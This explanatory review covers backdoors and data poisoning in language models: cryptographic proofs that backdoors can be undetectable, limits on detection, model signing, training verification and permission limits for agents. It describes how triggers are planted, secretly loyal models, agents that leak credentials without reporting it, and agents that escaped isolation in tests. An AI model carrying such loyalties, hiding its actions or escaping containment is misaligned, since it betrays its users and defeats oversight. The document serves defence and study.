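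In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported a more worrying pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open-weight model. The company gave the model programming tasks and added details irrelevant to the code. When the prompts contained no politically sensitive words, about 19% of the answers had serious security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did.

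This resembles a backdoor, with "Tibet" as the trigger and insecure code as the payload, but someone who had planted one would probably have made it more reliable. Nearly three quarters of the answers to the Tibet prompt had no serious flaw, while backdoors that researchers plant often work more than 90% of the time. Still, an attacker who wanted deniability might settle for a small increase in insecure code. CrowdStrike also tried many sensitive terms, and the largest effect among many comparisons usually overstates the true one.

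The insecure code could also be an unintended side effect of other training. Chinese developers have to make their models follow the government's line on certain subjects, and training a model to respond negatively to those subjects could make its other work worse whenever they come up. CrowdStrike considered this kind of side effect more plausible than deliberate training to write insecure code.

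Further tests could help distinguish the two explanations. Flaws all of one kind that a single attacker could exploit would suggest a plan. A side effect would be more likely if the code also got worse when prompts mentioned other subjects the model has learned to avoid. Either way, a firm whose prompts mention Tibet gets less secure code.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, proposes a scale for separating such cases into four categories: laboratory demonstrations, troubling behaviour in released systems where nobody has established intent, confirmed attacks, and hypotheses. CrowdStrike's result belongs in the second category, while nearly everything else known about backdoors in language models comes from laboratory demonstrations.

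In a review of evidence up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public record of a complete attack, in which a dormant backdoor, a trigger and an agent's permissions combine to cause damage across many systems. The separate incidents he lists involve malicious software packages, misused permissions and agents that got past their limits, not backdoored weights. He searched for one elaborate scenario, so his review doesn't rule out smaller cases.

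To confirm a real case, an investigator would need a trigger that reliably causes harmful behavior and evidence that someone planted the backdoor, such as the poisoned training examples or an earlier checkpoint without it. Outsiders can sometimes recover the trigger from the weights, but the developer usually has any surviving evidence that the backdoor was planted.

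## Mathematical limits on finding backdoors

Attackers who know how a detector works can often evade it, though a better detector might still catch them. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that defeats every practical detector, including those nobody has invented yet. Most of these models are much simpler than the ones people download, and the attacker needs to control more than the training text.

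### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare two ways to train a classifier, a model that answers +1 or −1. The honest procedure returns a classifier *h*. The malicious one returns a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input *x* slightly, into *x′*, so that *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *T*,

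P(*T* flags *h̃*) − P(*T* flags *h*) ≈ 0

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. For a backdoor to count as undetectable, every efficient test must flag backdoored models about as often as clean ones, so a flag is almost no evidence of a backdoor.

A black-box tester, such as a customer of an online service, can only send inputs to a model and read its answers. A white-box tester, such as a firm that downloads the model, has the complete weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because someone with the weights can also run every black-box test.

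Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a service that tells them how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

### A lock whose key nobody can guess

Their first theorem applies to any classifier and a tester with only black-box access. It assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These are enough to build digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature for a new message.

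The attacker builds the signature check into the model, next to the original classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the attacker's answer instead of the classifier's. Valid signatures are so rare that ordinary inputs never contain one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester without the secret key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

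This is true even if the tester can read the weights, but such a tester might notice the signature check, because only the signing key is hidden. A bank that found a signature check inside its loan model would have good reason to reject the model. A bank that recorded a successful attack could block that input, but couldn't use it to work out another input that would succeed.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves its weights unchanged. However, a firm that downloaded such a model and fine-tuned it would notice that the fine-tuning had no effect.

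### When the tester holds the weights

The white-box theorems cover much narrower classes of model. One is for networks with a single hidden layer of random Fourier features. Training starts by drawing random vectors *gᵢ* and offsets *bᵢ*, then learns only the final weights *wᵢ*:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)) )

The attacker picks a secret vector *s* and draws each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ* · *s* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

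To detect this, a tester would have to notice that random-looking vectors are bunched into thin layers along one unknown direction. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that this is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If that lattice problem is hard, no efficient tester can tell the backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. That proof relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern that involves only a few coordinates.

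The attacker changes only the random numbers. Even if the bank specified the training data and received a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training program on it, the model could still have a backdoor. To rule this out, the bank would have to supply the random numbers or get proof that they were generated randomly.

But this backdoor also has weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *s*, and then use the backdoor on any input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* notes that people without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor, so the key gives the attacker little extra power.

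That paper offers a stronger construction for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* inputs into *m* numbers, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The attacker gets a secret vector *z*. Adding *z* to an input *x* barely changes the output, even though *x* and *x* + *z* are far apart. This could let someone pass off an altered input as the original.

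If a network compresses *n* inputs into *m* numbers, even a tester with unlimited computing power would flag backdoored models at most about √(*m*/*n*) more often than clean ones, leaving out logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 numbers, the difference is at most about 10 percentage points. The limit exists because the two kinds of model are almost the same. Clean networks of this type also contain pairs of distant inputs with nearly equal outputs, but finding them is too hard for anyone who didn't plant one. The backdoor therefore consists mostly of the trainer's knowledge of such a pair, which a test of the weights can't reveal.

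*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the ReLU approach to pretrained image classifiers. It explains that the 2022 proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also studies modern networks and states that it lacks a full white-box proof for the same reason.

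*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. This method is far too slow for practical use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out that the clean models the theorem compares with backdoored ones must also contain scrambled programs, so the theorem doesn't show that a backdoored model would look like an ordinary one. According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic backdoor directly into a model's weights in 2024.

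### Detectors that must work against everyone

The results above concern backdoors built with cryptography. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) considers ordinary data poisoning. In its setting, an attacker may replace some of the *N* training examples with poisoned ones, and standard training then produces a model. The detector receives the weights and some clean data. It has to work for every pair of clean and poisoned data distributions that differ substantially from each other.

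They prove that no such universal detector can beat random guessing if the number of possible examples is infinite. For a large finite number |*X*|, an error rate of at most α requires roughly

*N* ≥ √(β |*X*| ln(1/(2α)))

where β sets how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. The bound holds even for a detector that has the entire training set and knows the clean distribution exactly.

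The birthday problem illustrates why. Suppose clean examples are random draws from all possible texts, and poisoned ones are random draws from a secret 1% of them. No single text looks wrong, and the smaller pool becomes detectable only when texts start to repeat. With texts of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 262,144, as in Bulut's models, detecting the poisoning with an error rate of 5% would require about 10²⁷⁰ training examples.

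Pichler and colleagues note that this result doesn't rule out useful detectors, because real attackers don't plant arbitrary patterns. But it means that every detector that works relies on some assumption about the attacker. Pichler and colleagues also observe that almost all published defences are tested only on backdoored models, with no false-positive rate reported for clean ones.

Another of their bounds applies when the detector knows exactly how the attacker poisons data. Let *t* be the total variation distance between the clean and poisoned distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With *k* poisoned examples on average, the error rate is at least

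1/2 − *kt*/2

If *k* is 100 and *t* is 0.001, even this detector is wrong at least 45% of the time. But the attacker gains little, because poison that subtle changes the probability of any training outcome by at most 10 percentage points.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024).

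1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function *f* from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x\** from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function *f\** from the class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, and has to say which.

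The defender can see the complete function. The random choice of trigger matters because an attacker who could choose it could easily make the two cases indistinguishable. The assumption of a random trigger fits an attacker who wants to be able to change the decision for any loan applicant who pays, but it fits less well if the attacker picks one convenient phrase in advance.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of about 1 − *d*ε, up to a constant factor, and can always do at least as well as a coin flip. Here *d* is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender repeatedly learns a function from random examples of the suspect function's answers and uses it to predict the answer for the new input. If most predictions disagree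 with the suspect function's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger.

A rare trigger therefore helps this defender, even though it makes a backdoor harder to find by random testing. If *d* were a billion and the backdoor affected one input in a trillion, the defender would fail about one time in a thousand, ignoring the constant. But the general method takes exponential time. It becomes efficient only for classes of functions that are efficient to learn.

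Some classes allow a much faster defence. For decision trees of limited size and uniformly random inputs, the defender runs the input through the tree once, with no training, and flags it if it ends at a very deep leaf. Only one input in 2^*k* reaches a leaf *k* steps down, so an attacker who wants to change very few answers has to use a deep leaf.

For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can express any efficient computation, however, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin flip if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, the attacker scrambles both the clean and the backdoored function. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction. They also note that a defender with the secret key used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger, so information about how a model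 was made can help even where examining the finished model does not.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works whether or not a model has a backdoor, even an undetectable one. The paper compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs.

The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers, with wraparound as on a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then use it again to add the two results. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the final answer is usually right. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes errors very rare, and the user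 doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that are accurate on average, a property the defender can check with random examples. The guarantees also require the true answers to have a simple mathematical form and the inputs to follow a known distribution, but they hold for any attacker.

| True answers are close to | What the defender obtains | Main cost |
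| --- | --- | --- |
| A Fourier-heavy function of yes-or-no inputs | A complete clean model | Some clean labelled examples |
| A linear function of *n* numbers | A clean answer for one input at a time | The suspect must be about 20*n* times as accurate as the answer the defender wants |
| A polynomial of degree *d* in *n* numbers | A clean answer for one input at a time | Errors can grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)^*d* |

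In the linear case, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input of interest. Each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input, so the attacker can't have corrupted the model's outputs for most such points without making it inaccurate overall. The defender runs the model on both points and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the correct output at the input of interest. The defender repeats this with new random points and takes the median of the estimates.

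A function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether an odd number of certain inputs are "yes". In a Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree, every parity that contributes to the sum has a substantial weight. An accurate model of the function must therefore reflect those parities, whatever backdoor it contains. The defender identifies the parities by querying the model, then estimates their weights from clean data to build a new model that keeps none of the attacker's choices.

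These guarantees show that an undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily permanent. But they don't extend to language models, because the right answer to a coding request isn't a number close to a linear function of the request, and nobody has described a distribution that covers all requests. With polynomials, errors could already grow by a factor of about 729,000 at ten inputs and degree three. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

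### Whether the assumptions still hold

*Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* notes that nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. It gives conditions under which their existence would follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described that month. One-way functions may still exist, but their existence can no longer be proved from that hypothesis. None of the undetectability proofs above assumes it.

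Two quantum attacks on lattice problems were also announced in 2026. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that three researchers refuted Simon's claim in August by proving that the algorithm can't work. In November, Anthropic published an attack that an internal Claude model had found on certain module lattices, whose extra structure makes encryption more efficient. The attack needs a quantum computer, and Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the weakest versions of current standards.

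The backdoor for random Fourier features relies on arbitrary lattices, not module lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen their foundations. The November papers therefore give no reason to doubt this theorem. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have found separate weaknesses, which prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency. If those weaknesses affect unstructured lattices, the theorem would need to be re-examined.

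A practical attack on those lattices would make the Fourier backdoor detectable. The deep-network backdoor would stay undetectable, because the proof that it can't be detected doesn't assume that any problem is hard to solve. But outsiders might then be able to find the colliding inputs themselves.

### What poisoned text can install

In the undetectability theorems, the attacker constructs the weights or controls the random numbers used in training. A publisher or an insider could do this, but a stranger who writes web pages couldn't. Kaneko proves that one common kind of data poisoning can't produce a cryptographic lock.

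In Kaneko's setting, the attacker has a secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers. The rule affects training only through labels. Examples that satisfy it are labelled with the payload, and the rest with normal answers. The training examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs the attacker wants the backdoor to work on. If training on *m* such examples installs the rule, a defender with *m* labelled examples of their own can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples therefore can't be installed this way.

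Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret turned the rule into a hard lattice problem, both stayed at chance.

This is of limited help to a firm because the defender needs about as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including triggered ones, and a firm that has just downloaded a model has none. It might get them from testing or from investigating a past attack. The theorem covers reconstructing a rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who design the training texts around the secret, as Bouaziz and colleagues did.

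An ordinary trigger phrase can stay hidden from random tests without cryptography, but the poisoning that plants it may leave traces in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that existing statistical defences would probably detect backdoors made by poisoning. Khilar thinks the weight-reading detector's success on ordinary backdoors fits Kaneko's argument, though attackers evaded that detector without cryptography by training their models against it.

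## Records of origin and limits on permissions

Nobody can yet rule out a backdoor by examining a model's weights, so a firm needs other grounds for using the model. It can check where the model came from, and it can restrict what the model can do in case that check wasn't enough.

### What a signature on a model file proves

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The standard relies on a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

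1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. The publisher lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key.
3. The firm downloads the files and the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.
4. The firm checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks that this key belongs to the publisher it expected.

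If an attacker alters the weights on a download server, their hashes no longer match the manifest. If the attacker rewrites the manifest too, the old signature no longer matches it. But the attacker could validly sign the new manifest with their own key, so users also need to check who signed it. IBM's instructions for its Granite models therefore have users specify the IBM address that must have signed the files. NVIDIA also uses the standard to sign each version of its models.

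A successful check proves who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but nothing about how the model behaves.

Signatures stop someone with access to a firm's servers from replacing a good model with a poisoned one, which no screening of training data can do. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends regularly comparing the weights in use with a reference hash. A firm that learns of a bad release can also use hashes to find every machine that has a copy.

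The original signature doesn't cover a fine-tuned or compressed copy. NIST warns that attackers can exploit common compression methods to make a model that looks harmless at full precision but is harmful once compressed (Vassilev et al., 2025). An audit of the signed original would miss the harmful behavior.

Sharif has proposed a chain of signed records that would run from the training data to each output. The proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and has not been adopted. Each party would sign for its own step, so an investigator would know whom to ask about it. A party could still sign a false statement, but the signature would make it hard to change the statement later or deny having made it.

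### Checking that given data produced given weights

A developer could prove more by letting someone check the training run. Repeating the whole run would take a lot of computation, and small differences in hardware arithmetic would keep the weights from matching exactly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check that takes less. The developer gives a verifier the training data, code, settings and checkpoints saved during training, and the verifier looks for signs that the developer made any of it up.

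Their first measure fixes the random numbers. The developer has to calculate the seed, the number from which a program generates all the others, from the data itself:

seed = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*dₙ*), *r*)

Here H is a hash function, the *d*s are the training documents, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the developer may choose. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document changes both, so a developer can't finish training and then find an innocent dataset that would have produced the same weights. This should also block the attack described by Goldwasser and colleagues in which the trainer hides a backdoor in the random numbers, because the trainer can no longer choose them freely.

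The second measure uses the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just trained on. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*,

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

In the experiments, memorisation of a document was highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and then faded. If a developer claims to have used a document between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, memorisation of it should jump at the tenth. The verifier can test this on 1% of the data.

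If something looks wrong, the verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next. With *W′ᵢ* for the verifier's result and *Wᵢ* for the developer's, the error is

‖*W′ᵢ* − *Wᵢ*‖ / ½(‖*W′ᵢ* − *Wᵢ*₋₁‖ + ‖*Wᵢ* − *Wᵢ*₋₁‖)

which is the distance between the two results as a share of the distance that training moved the weights. It is never quite zero, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance for hardware noise.

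Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. The checks exposed a record that combined two runs and another with invented checkpoints. Hidden extra data was harder to find. The memorisation test missed it because a verifier can't test documents it doesn't know about. But when the researchers secretly added 5% program code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and retraining on that segment confirmed the discrepancy.

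That 5% was about 25 million tokens, roughly 60 times as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small direct edits to the weights. The method is a promising way to check whether a developer has concealed a whole dataset, but it is poorly suited to detecting a few hundred concealed pages.

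Even a perfect check that a model was trained on its declared data would pass a model that an outsider had poisoned through the web, because the declared data would include the poisoned pages.

The lighter tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Retraining even one of 18 segments adds 5.6%, and the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce the run closely enough. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own examples during training and nobody can specify the data in advance. This is a serious gap, since developers use reinforcement learning to train agents.

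Secrecy may be the biggest obstacle, because developers would have to show the verifier their data, code and weights, which most of them guard closely. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer would disclose only hashes outside the cluster.

Membership inference, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses, needs no cooperation from the developer. Investigators try to tell from a model's answers whether a given document was in its training data. They must already have the document, so the method is more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding poisoned data.

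### What fully open models allow

Most open-weight developers publish the finished weights and little else. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. Much of the research on poisoning depends on this kind of openness. Graf and colleagues could test planted comments against OLMo's data filters, and Hu and colleagues followed the structure of the OLMo 3 training recipe to test whether a backdoor survives to the finished agent. Choi and colleagues could try their memorisation test on the Pythia models because the developers had published the exact order of the training data.

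For someone who only wants to use a model, the main benefit of a published corpus is that anyone can search it when researchers discover a new kind of poison. If they find suspicious documents, they can go back to a checkpoint from before the model trained on them and resume training without them. Comparing the two models would give strong evidence of whether the documents caused the behaviour. With an open-weight model, only the developer can do this.

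Banerjee suggests running the entire training dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the trigger is in the data, this could set off the backdoor and reveal the trigger. If running a model takes a third as much compute as training it, as Choi and colleagues assume, one pass would take a third of the compute used in the original run, and more if the model had to write long answers. Someone would also have to recognise the misbehaviour. The method would miss backdoors like those in *Phantom Transfer*, where the filters found no recognisable trigger in any example. It also assumes that nobody has removed the poisoned documents from the dataset since training.

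Attackers can study published data and filters too. So far this seems a minor drawback of publishing them, since the comments Graf and colleagues planted gained no significant advantage from the filters' feedback.

### Integrity and secret loyalties

Discussions of securing weights often focus on theft. Banerjee argues that this leaves out integrity, or keeping models free of secret or unauthorised changes. Altering the weights can affect everyone who uses the model, whereas copying them leaves the owner's model unchanged. Banerjee credits the research organisation RAND with a strong case for protecting weights from theft, but knows of no equivalent framework for integrity. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that more than 60% of US federal employees use AI every day, which gives hostile states a growing reason to tamper with it.

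Banerjee's best example from a released model was apparently an accident. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted many prompts online that bypass models' safety training. According to Banerjee, xAI trained Grok 4 on so many of these posts that a short prompt containing the researcher's name was enough to remove its safeguards. If so, and the model wasn't finding the posts through web search, a commercial model has already acquired a working backdoor from public text.

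In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) is most worried in the long run about secret loyalties. Banerjee defines a secretly loyal AI as one that advances the interests of a particular party, its principal, while concealing this from others, including the developer. The principal could be a foreign government or an executive at the AI company. Unlike a simple backdoor, a secret loyalty doesn't need a fixed trigger or payload. The model could look for opportunities to help its principal and pass the loyalty on to later models it helps train.

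Banerjee's argument assumes that training can reliably give a model a chosen disposition and that other people would have trouble proving the disposition was there. Banerjee finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain. The first is questionable because even developers with full control of training struggle to give models the dispositions they want, and an attacker working in secret should find it harder.

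The best objection is that a loyalty that shows rarely enough to stay secret will not do much harm. If it shows in one of every 1,000 ordinary situations, the chance that 10,000 varied tests all miss it is about one in 22,000. If it shows in one of every 100 million, the tests will almost certainly miss it, but it will appear only about once in 100 days in a service that handles a million requests a day. Banerjee raises the same difficulty for backdoors with common triggers, and concludes in the later essay that defenders have structural advantages.

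This is a good argument against crude loyalties. But it depends on testers recognising disloyal behaviour, and a slight slant in policy advice can look like an ordinary opinion. It also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real work. A model capable of scheming for someone might behave differently, so the argument is weakest against the models that Banerjee worries about most. A loyalty that rarely shows can still do harm if the one occasion on which the model acts is important enough.

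In early experiments, auditors' success has depended on how much they could inspect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that loyalties confined to narrow circumstances were hard to detect by questioning the model but detectable by monitoring its training data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an exercise in which researchers hid a goal in a model and challenged auditors to find it. Auditors with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. Both results support Banerjee's view that protecting training data and keeping signed records of it matter most. But if the principal is the developer's own chief executive, that person also controls the records.

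*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* adds the case of a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior is troubling, but people noticed it, and it doesn't by itself show that anyone planted it.

### What rules and guidance require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act includes cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. These systems must have, "where appropriate", technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning attacks, which manipulate training data or pretrained components. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act turns some broad ethical principles into legally binding requirements for these systems.

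The Act entered into force in August 2024, but Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late.

| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

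Systems on the market before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An ordinary coding assistant would normally fall outside both groups.

Article 15 doesn't prescribe a test for backdoors, and no existing test could show that a large model has none. A company will probably have to document sensible precautions instead. The article also refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which seems a poor description of a provider that plants a loyalty in its own model.

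In the United States, NIST's taxonomy is guidance, not law. It recommends published hashes and filtering for web data, and notes that organisations may be unable to audit weights the way they can often audit open-source software. NIST deliberately leaves open how an organisation should decide whether to use a model. Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, reported that NIST also planned more practical guidance, which would adapt federal agencies' existing security controls for AI systems, including agents.

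### Limiting what a compromised agent can do

NIST also advises treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that an attacker who controls the model's output can do little damage. This works even if no one finds the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in seven neurons, point out that the maximum harm depends on the agent's permissions, not the size of the edit.

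| Measure | What it prevents or reveals | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few permissions | An agent without a password can't leak it | The agent misuses access that the task requires |
| An isolated environment with a short list of permitted network addresses | Contact with an attacker's server, damage to other machines | Data leaves through a permitted service, or the isolation fails |
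| Human approval of risky actions | Deletions, payments, changes to live systems | A harmful action looks routine, or people approve out of habit |
| Logs that the agent can't alter | Actions that the agent leaves out of its reports | The first attack succeeds before anyone reads the log |

Several of the backdoors researchers have built would do much less damage under these restrictions. Hu and colleagues' agents download a script from an attacker's server and run it, but the download fails if the environment blocks unknown addresses. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents leak credentials without mentioning it in their replies. A separate record of commands and network traffic would show the leak, and an agent with only a temporary password for a test database would have little worth leaking.

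Isolation has to contain the agent as well as keep outsiders out. Zeng and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents got past isolation controls during internal security tests and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for those tests, so the incident is not typical of everyday use. It is still a reason to keep valuable credentials out of the environment altogether rather than rely on isolation to protect them.

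Human approval works best when people use it sparingly. If an agent runs 500 commands a day and a careful check takes 20 seconds, checking them all would take nearly three hours, and most people would soon approve without reading. If only ten of those commands delete files, spend money or publish something, checking just those ten takes a little over three minutes.

Splitting the work between models can also help. NIST suggests using several models with different permissions to defend against malicious instructions in web pages. A model that reads outside text could have no access to credentials and pass on only a few fields in a fixed format. A trigger hidden in the text would then be less likely to reach the model that can act on it. This separation wouldn't help against a trigger such as the date, which is available to every model.

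Companies broadly agree on these principles. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises their responses to NIST's request for advice on agent security. Several want every agent to have its own verifiable identity and limited authority that a machine can revoke at once. A firm could then cut off one misbehaving agent without locking out the employee it works for.

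### When the harm is in the answer

These restrictions don't stop a coding assistant from writing bad code, because the firm wants it to write code. Even if the assistant works in a sealed environment with no passwords or network access, its code leaves that environment when a programmer accepts it, and later runs with the finished product's permissions.

The firm can apply the same precautions at that point. If the product can contact only approved servers, code that sends traffic to any other server will fail. A subtle flaw in how the product checks passwords would still get through, because it needs no unusual access. Only a review or test that looks for that kind of flaw would catch it, and NIST cites research suggesting that engineers who rely too heavily on coding assistants may produce less secure code.

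Advice is even harder to contain. If a model slants a policy briefing or recommends the wrong supplier, the person who acts on it uses their own authority, so limits on the model's permissions don't prevent the harm. Logs would record the answer but not whether it was wrong. The firm needs to check the answer against an independent source, and a second model may not be independent if its developer trained it on the same poisoned pages.

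## Hallucination and reliance on a model's answers

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present a false statement as fact, so a firm would have to check its model's answers even if nobody had tampered with the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

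### Why clean training data still produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Roughly speaking, writing is at least as hard, because a model that writes well can also be used to judge statements. If true and false statements on some subject look alike, the model will misjudge some of them, so it will also write some falsehoods.

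To make this exact, they test the judge on a mixture. Half the statements come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are plausible false statements picked at random. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If *J* is the judge's error rate, then

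share of the model's output that is false ≥ 2*J* − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the judge's threshold and the share of the training text that does.

To prove this, suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share *s* of the false statements. Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes them with a total probability of at least *s*. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects a share *r* of the training text. Then the share of the model's own output that falls below the threshold must be within δ of *r*. Valid statements can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output below the threshold, because there are |V| of them and each one there has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is false. Adding the two parts gives a total probability of false output of at least *s* + *r* − |V|/|E| − δ, where *s*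 + *r* equals 2*J* because each kind of statement makes up half of the test.

Both subtracted terms are usually small. There are many more ways to get a fact wrong than right, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Pretraining tends to shrink δ, because if a model puts too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling its probabilities would improve its fit to the training text.

### Facts that appear only once

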